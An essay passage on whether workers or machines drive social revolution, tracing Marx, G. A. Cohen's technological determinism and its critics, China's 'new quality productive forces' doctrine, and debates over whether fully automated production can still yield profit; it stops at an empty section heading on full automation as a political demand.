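# Automation from Steam Power to Dark Factories, and Whether Workers or Technology Drive Revolution

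## Machines, labour and the idea of a revolutionary agent

Ever since steam-powered factories appeared, people have argued over whether machines transform society by themselves or whether some group of people, usually the working class, has to do it. Karl Marx gave both answers in a short speech on 14 April 1856, at a supper for the *People's Paper*, a newspaper of the Chartists, the British movement for working men's right to vote. He was representing London's revolutionary refugees and replying to a toast to the proletarians of Europe. In *Speech at anniversary of the People's Paper*, he called steam, electricity and the self-acting mule (a machine that spun thread without a worker pushing its carriage) "revolutionists of a rather more dangerous character" than Barbès, Raspail and Blanqui, three famous French insurgents. But he ended by assigning the revolution to the workers: "History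 is the judge — its executioner, the proletarian."

The two statements fit together because Marx thought industry produced both the pressure for revolution and the people who would carry it out. He said that machinery could shorten human labour, but in practice it starved and overworked the labourer. Some people lamented this, and others wanted to get rid of modern technology. Marx answered that the new forces needed new people to master them, and that these people were working men, "as much the invention of modern time as machinery itself". This assumes that factories continue to need workers. If they stop needing them, machines may still disrupt society, but it is no longer obvious who would carry out the revolution.

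The idea that machines themselves might liberate people was older than the speech and had already been satirised. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* describes a British caricature of 1828 in which an automaton with a steam engine for a belly and a head made of books advances on the clerks and clergy of the old order, while Justice lies in ruins and begs it to deliver her. The Tories had commissioned the series to mock people who expected industrial technology and public education to bring political emancipation.

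### Mechanisation, automation and the dark factory

Mechanisation means using powered machines for physical work that people or animals used to do, while people still guide the machines. In automation, machines also control the task, without a person guiding each step.

Marx made a similar distinction in *Capital Volume One*. He divided developed machinery into a motor, such as a steam engine; a transmission of shafts, wheels and belts; and a working machine that holds the tool. He thought the industrial revolution of the eighteenth century began with the working machine. A spinner's hands and feet limited how many threads he could spin, and Marx joked that people who could spin two at once were almost as scarce as two-headed men. The spinning jenny worked 12 to 18 spindles from the start. The spinner who had drawn and twisted the thread now turned the machine, watched it and corrected its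 mistakes.

Marx considered production automated when the machine made every movement that the material required and the worker only attended it. Some of his examples are plainly cases of control. One device stopped a drawing frame whenever a strand of fibre broke, and another stopped the power loom as soon as the shuttle's bobbin ran out of thread. Before these devices, a worker had to notice the problem and act. Automation is therefore much older than the computer, and a Victorian mill could contain both mechanised and automated work.

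A dark factory is a plant, or part of one, that can produce without people on the floor. Engineers also call this lights-out manufacturing. A machine shop that runs unattended overnight qualifies, even if a crew loads the metal in the evening and removes the parts in the morning. People elsewhere may still design the product, program the machines and repair them.

### Tasks, jobs, occupations and labour as a whole

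Several steps separate a machine taking over a task from the disappearance of work, though arguments about automation often begin with the first and end with the second. In most mills, the self-acting spinning mule took over the task of running in the carriage, but the occupation remained because someone still had to attend the machine. When Marx wrote, fine-spinning mills still needed the worker's help with the carriage too.

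In envelope-making, by contrast, one man folded the paper, another applied the gum, a third turned the flap over and a fourth embossed the emblem. Then a single machine took over all four tasks and made more than 3,000 envelopes an hour. Because each man had done only one task, the machine eliminated their jobs, and the occupation disappeared wherever the machine spread.

Labour as a whole can fare differently from the workers a machine displaces. The envelope hands could look for other work, and machines created new trades. Marx observed that spinning mules and steam engines existed before anyone made a living solely by building them, and that machine-making later split into many separate branches. Employment in the original trade also depends on demand, because total hours equal output multiplied by hours per unit. If a machine cuts the labour needed for each envelope by 40 per cent, the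 firm needs only 60 per cent of the old hours to make the same number of envelopes. If it then sells two-thirds more envelopes, it needs all the old hours again (0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1).

Displacement, the loss of tasks by labour to machines, may or may not reduce total employment. *Nowhere to Go*, a 2017 essay in The Brooklyn Rail on old and new fears of automation, concludes that machinery historically "never quite made workers purely and simply redundant". This historical claim leaves open whether later machines are different in kind.

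### What a revolution changes

Marxist writers describe economic change in terms of the forces and relations of production. The forces are the tools, machines, materials, knowledge and labour power that people use to produce. The relations cover who owns and controls those forces, and on what terms others work. The best-known statement of how the two interact is in Marx's *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), which says that at a certain stage the productive forces come into conflict with the existing relations of production or, in legal language, with property relations. Relations that once helped the forces to develop become their "fetters", and an era of social revolution begins.

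Derek Sayer (1987), in *The Violence of Abstraction*, pointed out that in this short passage Marx either gave no definition of his key terms or defined them through one another. Marx also does not name a class that makes the revolution. He says only that men become conscious of the conflict "and fight it out".

According to Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), the philosopher G. A. Cohen took Marx's "forces of production" to include both the non-human means of production and human labour power. Someone can therefore believe that the forces of production drive history without believing that machines do, because the forces also include workers and their skills.

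The forces and relations of production can also change separately. An owner who replaces a staffed plant with a dark factory changes the forces of production but still owns the plant and its output. Workers who seize an old plant and run it with the same machines change only the relations.

Copernicus used "revolution" for the regular, repeating motions of the heavens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Revolution* recounts how the word's political use came to stress irregular and unique events instead. A political revolution changes who governs, and a social revolution changes how production is owned and organised, though one upheaval can do both. In an 1844 reply to his former co-editor Arnold Ruge, Marx argued that every revolution is social in so far as it dissolves the old society and political in so far as it brings down the old ruling power.

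In *States and Social Revolutions*, a comparison of France, Russia and China, Theda Skocpol defined a social revolution as a rapid, basic transformation of both the state and the class structure, accompanied and partly carried through by class-based revolts from below. Her definition, which *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution* (2014) reproduces in full, works well for the cases she studied. But it settles too much of the question of whether workers or technology drive revolution, because requiring revolt means that no machine could make a social revolution. The phrase "industrial revolution" favours the opposite answer, because anyone who uses it has already accepted that new machinery can be a revolution.

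It is better to define revolutionary agency without specifying who or what makes the revolution. It is then the capacity to bring about a basic change in who owns, who rules and who works, together with the role of bringing about that change.

### Three meanings of "agent"

People use the word "agent" in at least three ways. It can mean anything that causes a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that agency in this broad sense is "virtually everywhere", because things are always causing changes in one another. Frost, for example, is an agent when it splits a rock. More often, philosophers mean a being that acts intentionally, usually for a reason. In politics, an agent of a class or cause is someone who serves its interests, knowingly or not.

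The steam engine shows that something can be a major cause of revolution without being an agent. Engels's unfinished 1876 essay *The Part played by Labour in the Transition from Ape to Man* describes the engine as the instrument that would do more than any other to revolutionise social relations throughout the world. But the engine had no aims. The men who built it did, though Engels wrote that they "had no idea" what they were preparing. They resemble the person in a stock philosophical example who turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, with the engine in the place of the light.

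Engels thought that the steam engine first concentrated wealth in a few hands and put the bourgeoisie, the class of owners, in command of society. He thought it later gave rise to a struggle between the bourgeoisie and the proletariat, which he expected to end in the bourgeoisie's overthrow. If he was right, the engine served the owners' interests first and the workers' later, though nobody had planned either result.

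Even the claim that the steam engine caused the industrial revolution needs qualifying. Marx wrote in *Capital* that steam engines had existed since the late seventeenth century but had not led to an industrial revolution by 1780. The new working machines came first and created the need for a better engine, which James Watt's double-acting engine met. Because it ran on coal and water and could be installed almost anywhere, manufacturers could concentrate production in towns. Marx says that Watt's 1784 patent described the engine as "an agent universally applicable in Mechanical Industry". "Agent" here means a cause, and the engine's effect still depended on the manufacturers who bought it and the workers who tended the machines it drove.

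People, too, can deliberately pursue one end while serving another. In his 1844 reply to Ruge, Marx wrote that the workers who rose in Lyon saw themselves as soldiers of the republic when they were really "soldiers of socialism", though one may question who is entitled to say what they were really fighting for. In the same article he called the proletariat the "active agent" of German emancipation, and there he seems to have meant all three things together.

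Skocpol opposed the view that revolutions are made intentionally, and explained them by the breakdown of states and by peasant revolt. *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution* objects that the Chinese Communist Party's strategy and organisation were vital to its success, and that other outcomes were possible. If Skocpol is right, the contrast between workers who intend a revolution and machines that merely cause one matters less, because nobody would have steered the outcome in either case.

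### The argument that agency has passed to technology

The case for saying that technology has taken over the working class's historical role has four steps:

1. Machines are replacing labour.
2. Workers' power to change society rests on their place in production.
3. Society goes on changing, and technology is what transforms it.
4. So revolutionary agency has passed from workers to technology.

The argument works only if "replacing labour" means that employers need workers less overall, or at least less in the places where a stoppage hurts, and not just that machines take over tasks. This is because the second step concerns structural power, which workers get from their place in production or from the scarcity of their labour. A few people who can halt an assembly line can cost its owner far more than their wages. Workers also have associational power, which comes from organising in unions,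 parties and councils, and a defender of the argument has to say that this weakens once structural power is gone.

The threat of replacement may be enough to weaken workers while most of them still have jobs. James Boggs, a Detroit car worker and writer quoted in The Brooklyn Rail, saw no "serious sentiment for striking" after automation arrived. He thought the threat of substitution had been decisive in ending the strike movement of the mid-1950s, though this is one participant's judgement.

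Marx also supplied the famous slogan behind the third step: the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Donald MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine*, thought the line was one of the best summaries of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and explains the form society takes. He also thought the line was historically inaccurate and a misleading guide to Marx. The step itself is also imprecise, because new technology can transform how people shop, travel and talk without changing ownership. Only changes in who owns, rules and works support a conclusion about revolution.

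The weakest point is the move to the conclusion. The first two steps are about a power that people can use on purpose, while the third is about causes. Technology was already causing social upheaval in 1856, when Marx also expected the workers to act, so the fact that it does so now cannot by itself show that anything has passed from workers to technology. The argument also depends on the assumption that if workers lose their agency, something else must acquire it, but perhaps nothing does. A more modest conclusion is that technology now brings about basic changes in who owns, rules and works without any organised class setting out to make them. This conclusion avoids both problems, and evidence can count for or against it.

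Writers who hold that automation transforms society without a revolutionary class accept all four steps, at least in this modest form. The main rival views reject at least one of them. Those who expect workers to remain the agents of change deny that machines are replacing labour as a whole. Others deny that technology is an independent source of change. *Vectors for Workers*, a March 2026 paper by Matteo Pasquinelli, treats AI as part of an automation of knowledge at least as old as the industrial revolution. It builds on Marx's account of machinery as a means of getting more surplus value out of workers, and reads that account backwards, starting from workers' resistance. Writers who look to the surplus population, the people whom employers do not need or need only irregularly, deny that people need a place in production to have the power to change society. Cohen and others who think productive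 technology drives history accept much of the third step but deny the conclusion, because people still have to carry the change through. Those who fear that full automation would leave most people without leverage agree that workers lose their power, but think this power goes to whoever owns or commands the machines, not to technology.

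## The case that productive technology drives history

Marx's line about the hand-mill and the steam-mill comes from *The Poverty of Philosophy*, his 1847 polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. On its own, the line implies that machines determine the form of society, but Marx also described causes running the other way. English manufacturers turned to machinery, he wrote, when the market had grown too large for manual labour to supply. Workshops came before the machines. To set up workshops, merchants needed accumulated capital and people with no other living, such as retainers dismissed by feudal lords and peasants driven off the land by landowners. He traced most inventions after 1825 to clashes between workers and employers. He called machinery "merely a productive force" and classed the workshop that used it as a social relation of production.

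Anyone who thinks technology drives history therefore has to explain how tools can shape society when society also shapes the tools. Marx gave part of an explanation in the preface to his 1859 *Contribution*, where he held that the relations of production suit the stage that the productive forces have reached. He added that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that no higher relations replace the old ones until the material conditions for them have matured. On this view, workers cannot achieve socialism just by deciding to, because the technology has to be ready. But Marx did not explain how a level of technology brings about the relations that suit it.

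G. A. Cohen tried to supply the explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He defended the view, quoted by the socialist site Left Voice, that "history is, fundamentally, the growth of human productive power", and that forms of society rise and fall as they help or hinder that growth. Left Voice objects that Marx left class struggle out of the Preface to get past the Prussian censor. Yet Levine and Wright, who rejected Cohen's theory in *Rationality and Class Struggle* (1980), thought it was very likely Marx's own.

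### The five theses

Levine, a philosopher, and Wright, a sociologist, divided Cohen's argument into five theses. The first, compatibility, is that a given level of productive forces can coexist with only a limited range of relations of production. Cohen argued that slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society of computer technology, because people educated enough to work the computers would revolt and win.

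Cohen matched types of society to the size of their surplus, which is what people produce beyond the producers' own needs. Without a surplus, nobody can live off the work of others, so there are no classes. A small surplus makes a ruling class possible, and Cohen thought it also made one necessary, because producers living near subsistence would not willingly make the sacrifices that growth requires. Capitalism needs a moderately large surplus so that owners can keep investing in new methods, and a society that has left classes behind needs a massive one.

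Even if slavery and high technology cannot coexist, it doesn't follow that technology comes first, because slavery could instead prevent high technology from developing. A slave society that never develops computers fits this rule just as well as a computerised society without slaves.

Cohen used the development thesis to break the tie. It holds that the productive forces tend to grow throughout history. He based it on human nature and the human situation, arguing that people face scarcity, are intelligent enough to find better ways of working, and are rational enough to adopt them and seldom go back. In a 1983 essay that Roemer reprinted in *Analytical Marxism* (1986), Cohen measured this growth by how little labour it takes to meet the producers' inescapable physical needs. Suppose farmers spend nine-tenths of their working time feeding themselves, which leaves one-tenth to support anyone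 else. If better tools let them feed themselves in half their working time, the surplus time is five times as large, and a different kind of society becomes possible.

Cohen saw no comparable force pushing the relations of production in one direction, so over time the symmetry breaks. The productive forces eventually reach a level that the existing relations cannot accommodate, and the relations become fetters. Levine and Wright call this the contradiction thesis. A society could restore the fit by returning to cruder technology, but according to the transformation thesis, people do not willingly give up what they have gained, so the relations change instead. The optimality thesis holds that people then adopt the relations best suited to further growth, since it would be irrational to replace one obstacle with another. Cohen needed this last step because if several kinds of society could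 follow the old one, technology would not explain which of them did.

Optimality is also the hardest of the five to test. Class societies before capitalism mostly did little to encourage technical progress. Cohen replied that their relations of production could still have been the best available at the time, even if they were not what made production grow. That may be so, but unless someone can specify the alternatives and how they would have performed, the relations in almost any stagnant society will count as optimal.

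He argued that capitalism fetters production because firms producing for exchange use higher productivity to expand output rather than to reduce toil. If new machines double output per hour, a society can make the same goods in half the time or twice the goods in the same time, and capitalist firms tend to make twice the goods. Capitalism, he wrote, "brings society to the threshold of abundance and locks the door". He did not predict that capitalists would stop innovating. By his standard, a highly automated economy that kept people in unpleasant work would count as fettered even if its technology were advancing faster than ever.

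### Explaining something by its effects

Cohen accepted that the relations of production strongly affect how fast technology advances. He reconciled this with the primacy of technology through functional explanation, which accounts for a thing by the effect it has. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. This explanation rests on a fact that was true before the bones evolved, which is that hollow bones would make flight easier. Natural selection then favoured birds that had them, so the explanation doesn't require a flight to cause the bones that made it possible. In the same way, Cohen argued, a set of relations prevails because relations of that kind would promote technology and so raise production from the level it has reached.

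He illustrated the idea with a story that Jacobin quotes. A poor and equal community realises that treadmills on the riverbank would irrigate its land. Everyone sees the benefit, but nobody volunteers to tread, so the villagers draw lots. The work is so unpleasant that the treaders need strict supervision, and many villagers apply to supervise them. A class structure of supervisors, farmers and treaders gradually forms. These new relations arise because the treadmills could not run without them. But the story assumes that the villagers discuss the plan together and agree on what would count as an improvement, and that no existing ruling class stands to lose by it.

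Cohen's theory needs a mechanism that plays the role in society that natural selection plays in biology. He suggested two for the growth of large factories. Owners may notice the savings that size brings, or large factories may outlast small ones whatever their owners intended. Neither mechanism easily explains how one whole economic order replaces another. Jon Elster, another philosopher of the analytical school that Cohen helped to found, complained that Cohen had offered no general mechanism for societies.

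Cohen admitted in 1983 that nobody had a good account of how productive forces bring about the relations that suit them. He defended the explanation anyway, arguing that a child can know that a match lit because someone struck it without knowing about friction or oxygen. The comparison is of limited help because people have seen countless matches struck, whereas there are few cases of one economic order replacing another, and those cases differ in many ways besides technology. With so few cases, the explanation's credibility depends largely on identifying a mechanism.

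### Where class struggle comes in

Class struggle was the part of the mechanism that Cohen could identify. In his essay in Roemer's collection, he was willing to accept that it is always essential to social transformation, but as the immediate cause rather than the underlying one. Strategy and alliances may decide particular battles, he argued, but in the long run the class best able to develop the productive forces at the time wins. The prospect of thriving production attracts allies from other parts of society, and a class that cannot offer it will tend to lose power soon after seizing it.

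The strongest version of the technological view therefore still treats workers as the people who make the revolution. When a critic accused Cohen of giving that role to inventors and scientists, Cohen answered that Marx had called on workers, not technicians, to revolutionise society. Workers could bring about the change, and the exhaustion of capitalism and the availability of enough productive power would explain why they acted and succeeded. In Cohen's theory, technology changes society only because people want what it can give them, whereas the philosopher Nick Land dispenses with human purposes.

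In Cohen's theory, the class best able to develop production tends to gain power, whether or not it is the working class. Cohen expected it to be the proletariat, but this was a further belief about who could make the best use of advanced technology. If automation left the design and running of production to owners, engineers or state planners, they might meet his criterion instead.

Cohen and his admirers took the Soviet collapse as support for the theory. As Jacobin puts the argument, the theory would have been refuted if a country that was half-feudal in 1917 had become a flourishing society beyond capitalism. The collapse fits Cohen's prediction that premature revolutions end in a return to capitalism. But the Soviet Union industrialised without private capitalists, and Levine and Wright had objected that Cohen never addressed the possibility of a class society that develops production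 without accumulating capital.

### An interest in change and the capacity to achieve it

Levine and Wright's main objection is that Cohen explains why people would want a new society but not how they become able to create one. Class capacities, meaning a class's organised ability to pursue its interests successfully, depend on organisation, ideas and material resources. Cohen treated these capacities as following from interests in the long run. Levine and Wright argued that they depend largely on the relations of production themselves, and also on the state and ideology, and that technology therefore cannot explain them.

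Levine and Wright thought that most peasants under feudalism would probably have preferred a life without lords or technical progress to one of slow progress under exploitation. The peasants could not act on that preference, and lords who needed revenue for war set the direction in which production developed. The scarcity that mattered was the lords', and it came from military competition rather than a universal human wish to save labour. If that is right, the development thesis already assumes the social relations it is supposed to explain.

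In modern capitalism, separate job ladders and racial or national divisions split the working class, and parliamentary politics draws working-class parties from revolution towards reform. Technology can weaken workers further. Better transport and telecommunications let companies spread production around the world and exploit divisions between workers in different countries. New means of repression make insurrection harder, and managers come to monopolise technical knowledge. But technical change has also gathered workers in large factories and improved communication among them, so Levine and Wright argued that it does not consistently strengthen or weaken them.

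A class that could win a revolution might still not attempt one, because revolution is dangerous and an individual who stays at home will share in most of its benefits. Levine and Wright thought that people overcome this problem when they value the struggle itself as an expression of solidarity or anger. But the theory doesn't explain why wasted productive potential would lead people to value the struggle in this way. Defeat in war more clearly reduces the danger of revolution than an inefficient use of machines does, because it weakens the state's power to repress.

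If a company replaces 900 of the 1,000 workers at a plant with machines, the 900 have a stronger interest than before in a society where everyone shares in what the machines produce. But they have lost the workplace where they met, perhaps the union branch it supported, and the ability to stop production. Automation has raised their interest in revolution and reduced their capacity for it, whereas Cohen's theory needs the two to rise together. The 100 who remain may still be able to halt the plant, though they have jobs to protect. How much capacity survives depends on factors that the technology does not determine, such as whether the union organises the whole industry and whether it keeps the unemployed as members. Automation could therefore make revolution less likely even while giving people good reasons for it.

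### Cohen's later replies

Cohen conceded much of this. In the 1983 essay he listed Levine and Wright among the "good criticisms" of his failure to explain what activates a new class and what ensures its victory. He said these were the questions that needed attention, but he did not answer them.

G. A. Cohen did revise other parts of the theory. *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, a sympathetic but sceptical examination by the philosopher Joshua Cohen, traces two changes. The first concerns fettering. G. A. Cohen no longer required production to stagnate. In the revised theory, relations of production are fetters if production does less well under them than it would under some alternative, and doing well may mean a better way of life, not just a larger national product. This allows the theory to apply to a capitalism that keeps innovating, but makes it vaguer. Joshua Cohen asks whether more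 work for more pay is an improvement, and whether a higher average makes up for greater inequality. An economy of nearly workerless factories might have the highest output of any available arrangement and still leave many people worse off, so whether its relations were fetters would depend on the measure chosen.

The second change narrowed the theory's scope. "Restricted" historical materialism explains religion, law or politics only where they matter to the economy. Joshua Cohen narrowed it further, to the claim that productive power tends to grow and that nothing outside production can stop it. Such a theory could be true and still fail to explain the end of a form of slavery, or the extension of political rights, if production would have grown equally well without these changes. This is a serious loss for a theory of revolution, because who rules and who is free are among the things people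 most want it to explain.

### Brenner on why technology advances

In another essay in Roemer's collection, the historian Robert Brenner challenged the theory's starting point. He accepted that useful techniques appeared before capitalism, but denied that people generally had reason to adopt them. Most peasants had direct access to land and could feed themselves. Specialising in a crop for sale exposed them to hunger when harvests were poor and food was expensive, so they grew a range of necessities and sold only what was left over. Lords lived by taking part of the peasants' product by force. They could not dismiss peasants who possessed their own land, so they had trouble getting them to work carefully with better tools. A lord who wanted more income usually gained more by spending on soldiers than on equipment. Production therefore tended to stagnate, even though both peasants and lords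 were acting sensibly.

Capitalist property relations make different behaviour sensible. Producers who have lost direct access to the land must buy their food and tools, so they must sell goods, and to do that they must keep their costs in line with their competitors'. They specialise, invest and innovate because otherwise they will go out of business. Property relations therefore determine whether technology advances continuously or only now and then. A manufacturer may need a labour-saving machine because his rivals have installed it, while a landlord who can simply raise his peasants' dues may have little interest in the same machine.

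Cohen could accept part of this, since his functional explanation requires capitalist relations to promote technology, but he and Brenner disagree about why capitalism arose. Brenner thought it was an unintended result of conflicts in which lords and peasants were both mostly defending what they had. If so, its benefits for production do not explain why it arose. They might still explain why it spread, because societies with better technology can outcompete or conquer others. That claim is more plausible than Cohen's but narrower, since technology would help determine which social orders last but not which revolutions occur.

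*What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory of History* (Chibber, 2011) argues that the dispute depends on how tightly the productive forces limit what can follow a social order in crisis. If only one set of relations of production would keep production developing, class struggle just brings about a result that was already fixed, but if several would, struggle decides among them. Chibber reviewed two attempts to rescue Cohen's theory by loosening the limits and concluded that, where they become plausible, they turn into theories of class struggle. Automation seems to set only loose limits, since robots work in both private and state-owned factories and nothing about them rules out a cooperative. The machines alone are therefore unlikely to determine who will own them.

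### "New quality productive forces"

China's leadership officially aims to fit the relations of production to the productive forces. Xi Jinping introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" on a visit to the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang in September 2023. In a speech to the Politburo on 31 January 2024, he described them as advanced productive forces led by innovation, which arise from technological breakthroughs, new combinations of the factors of production and industrial upgrading. He said the relations of production must suit the development of the productive forces, and called for deeper reform to achieve this. The Communist Party's Central Committee included the doctrine in its reform decision of July 2024 and its October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

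The Chinese doctrine uses the vocabulary of Marx's 1859 Preface, but the state is now the agent of change. Marx expected an era of social revolution once relations of production became fetters on the productive forces. Under the doctrine, party and government remove these fetters by reforming research, education, finance and the markets for technology and data. Workers figure mainly as talent to be trained. In one respect this helps Cohen's theory, because officials who deliberately adapt economic relations to new technology are the kind of mechanism he lacked, much like the villagers with their treadmills. But these officials, unlike the villagers, already hold power. Cohen expected ruling classes to defend relations that served them even after those relations began to hold back production, and the doctrine offers no way to remove a fetter that the leadership wants to keep.

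## The case that automation transforms society without a revolutionary class

In G. A. Cohen's theory, people still have to change the relations of production once the technology is ready. A bolder view is that automation will transform society whether or not any class sets out to do it. Some Marxists expect machines to destroy the profits that keep capitalism going. The British philosopher Nick Land goes further and treats capitalism itself as the revolution. Left-wing advocates of full automation share much of this confidence in machines but rely on organised people to change ownership.

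### The "Fragment on Machines"

The idea that machines could undermine capitalism goes back to Marx's notebooks of 1857–58, published long after his death as the *Grundrisse*. In about twenty pages now called the "Fragment on Machines", Marx described automatic machinery as one great automaton, with the workers as its "conscious linkages". The machine now had the skill and strength that the worker used to have. Employers had mostly reached this point by dividing a craft into ever simpler motions until a mechanism could perform them. Marx thought that at a later stage, invention becomes a business and firms apply science directly to production.

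The worker then stands beside the process as its "watchman and regulator". Output depends less on how long people work than on the science built into the machines. If one attendant watches a line that fills 10,000 bottles an hour, and better machinery raises this to 20,000, society gets twice as many bottles for the same hour of attendance. Hours worked are therefore a poor guide to its wealth.

Marx inferred that labour time would have to stop being the measure of wealth, and that production based on exchange value would then break down. He called capital a "moving contradiction" because it pushes labour time towards a minimum while keeping it as the measure and source of wealth. Capitalists save their workers' time, then fill it with more work for profit. Marx preferred the standard of an 1821 pamphlet whose author thought a nation truly wealthy when people worked six hours a day instead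 of twelve.

Read alone, this argument seems to require no revolutionary class, and Marx even wrote that capital "works towards its own dissolution". But he also wrote that direct labour remains indispensable, though subordinate, and that the mass of workers "must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour". Machines give workers a reason to take over and the means to live well afterwards, but workers still have to act. He added that machinery need not be capital, since it would stay useful under different social relations, just as gold would if it stopped being money. The breakdown of production for exchange therefore doesn't determine who will own the machines.

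These are rough notes, and scholars disagree about how far to rely on them. *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of the text, argues that it is mainly about fixed capital (machinery and other lasting equipment) and that it departs from Marx's main line of thought. Marxists who expect automation to undermine capitalism don't have to rely on the notes, though, because Marx's theory of profit supports a similar conclusion with a more exact argument.

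### Why profit might depend on workers

According to the labour theory of value, the value of a commodity is the labour time that people normally need to make it, including the labour that went into its materials and machines. To keep the argument simple, Marx assumed in the first volume of *Capital* that prices were proportional to values, though the two are not the same.

Ian Wright, in *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), explains the theory with a restaurant. The cost of a meal includes the cost of the vegetables and a small part of the cost of the oven, which gradually wears out. Marx called such inputs "constant capital" because they pass on their value without adding to it. He called capital spent on labour power "variable capital" because workers can add more value than they are paid in wages. If the cooks need four hours to replace the value of their wages but work for eight,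 the owner keeps the value they add in the other four. Marx called this "surplus value" and saw it as the source of profit.

The rate of profit is surplus value divided by everything the owner has laid out. Suppose that workers always produce as much surplus as they receive in wages:

| Machinery and materials | Wages | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
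| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The outlay is 100 each time. As owners shift it from wages to machines, their profit shrinks, and it disappears with the last worker.

Owners can resist this, up to a point, by driving workers harder or paying them less. But the workers who receive 5 add only 10 of new value, so even if they worked for nothing the owner would gain 10 on an outlay of 95, or about 10.5 per cent. Better technology also makes machines cheaper. If the machinery and materials cost 47.5 instead of 95, the same surplus of 5 gives a rate of about 9.5 per cent. Cheaper machines and harder work could hold profits up for a long time, and we can't tell from the theory alone how long, but they can't produce a surplus where nobody works.

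In *Robots*, the economist Michael Roberts (2018) expects capitalism to run into trouble well before full automation, and never to reach it. Firms install robots only if they hope to profit from them, but as more firms do so, average profitability falls and slumps get worse. On this account, owners undermine capitalism by competing with one another, even if no class intends the result.

### Profit in an economy without workers

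A single profitable dark factory would not refute the labour theory of value. Marx thought that owners move their capital to wherever returns are highest, and that this tends to even out the rate of profit. Suppose two firms each invest 100. One spends 60 on machinery and materials and 40 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of 40. The other spends all 100 on machinery and materials and employs nobody. If competition evens out their returns, they divide the surplus equally and each earns 20 per cent. Both products sell for 120, although the automated firm's has a value of 100 and the other firm's a value of 140, so the automated firm's profit comes from the other firm's workers.

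Counterfire, a British socialist site, uses this reasoning to explain how highly automated firms could earn above-average profits while the general rate of profit declines. The same reasoning makes the theory hard to test in any one plant, because Marxists and their critics can both expect a dark factory to be profitable. They disagree about what would happen if every firm automated that way.

According to Roberts, the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev imagined an economy in 1898 in which machines did everything, and pointed out that it would still produce a large surplus. If the owners begin the year with machines worth 100, and end it with machines and goods worth 110 after the machines have replaced whatever wore out, they have earned 10 per cent without any workers. If the machines only make more machines like themselves, 100 machines become 110, and the rate of return is 10 per cent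 whatever a machine costs.

Roberts's claim that Dmitriev wanted to refute Marx's theory of value may be too simple. According to the HET Website's *Vladimir Karpovich Dmitriev, 1868-1913*, Dmitriev presented his essays in their subtitle as an attempt to unite the labour theory of value with the theory of marginal utility, which explains value by what one more unit of a good is worth to its user.

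The Italian economist Piero Sraffa later worked out prices and profits from the real wage and the physical quantities of goods used and produced. Gehrke and Kurz (2006), in *Sraffa on von Bortkiewicz*, think he probably first learned of Dmitriev in 1943, through another economist's essay, after he had developed much of this approach. Sraffa saw that however far back one traces production, people are always working with equipment that someone has already produced. The rate of profit therefore has a finite maximum, which owners would receive if wages fell to zero. Economists who use his method can calculate a rate of profit without first measuring labour time.

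Ian Steedman applied this method to robots in 1985, in a reply to Tessa Morris-Suzuki's *Robots and Capitalism* (1984). That paper had argued that in automated manufacturing, surplus value could come only from the people who design new software and production methods. Firms would have to keep innovating to maintain their profits, and even this would work only for a time, because they would probably automate the software industry too.

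Steedman, in a reply also called *Robots and Capitalism*, imagined an economy in which three industries make software, hardware and a consumer good. Each period, they use up all their software and hardware, replace it, and have one unit of the consumer good left over. At first only the software industry employs anyone, and its workers receive half of that unit in wages. The rate of profit is 13.31 per cent. Once the software industry automates as well, nobody works and surplus value is zero, yet the rate of profit rises to 31.73 per cent.

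In this example, automation raises the owners' rate of return because they no longer pay wages and their equipment becomes cheaper. By a rough calculation, their software and hardware are worth about 3.75 units of the consumer good before the change and bring them half a unit each period, a return of about 13 per cent (0.5 ÷ 3.75). Afterwards, the same equipment is worth about 3.15 units and brings them the whole unit, a return of about 32 per cent (1 ÷ 3.15). Steedman concluded that full automation exposes a limit of the labour theory of value, not of capitalism.

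Chris Arthur (1998), writing on a mailing list for political economists, accepted Steedman's numbers but argued that the owners' income was "quasi rents" rather than profit. He compared it to what landowners receive for scarce land, except that an automated factory is not a natural resource. Roberts argues that only labour power creates exchange value, so a robot economy would have no profit and would no longer be capitalist. Arthur and Roberts may be right about what to call it, but the owners in Steedman's example still have all the machines and live on what the machines produce. If this counts as the end of capitalism, it can happen without anyone else getting the machines.

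Wright defends Marx but thinks many Marxists have answered this kind of challenge badly. In his example, a taxi company replaces a driver hidden in a box with a robot that costs exactly as much as the driver's wages and drives the same way. Passengers notice nothing and the company's profits stay the same, so the robot seems to produce a surplus just as the driver did. Replying that value is by definition a relation between people doesn't resolve the problem, because the dispute is over whether that definition explains profit. Critics can also point out that one could measure the surplus in oil, corn or energy as easily as in labour time.

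Wright argues that human labour is special because people can work harder, meaning longer or more intensely for the same pay, and smarter, by discovering techniques that make food, clothing or heating cheaper. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objects that he badly misrepresents Marx. Whatever Marx meant, Wright accepts that machines could in principle do everything people do. A machine that discovered a cheaper way to grow food would be working smarter in his sense, so his argument shows that human labour is special only as long as people do the inventing.

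I think Steedman's example refutes the claim that full automation must abolish private owners' income, though it doesn't show that the transition would be free of crises. Even if Roberts is right about the crises, a slump doesn't transfer a factory to its workers or to the public. Owners may close plants, cut wages or sell out to larger rivals. Anyone who expects automation to end capitalism still has to explain who takes over the machines.

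### Full automation as a political demand

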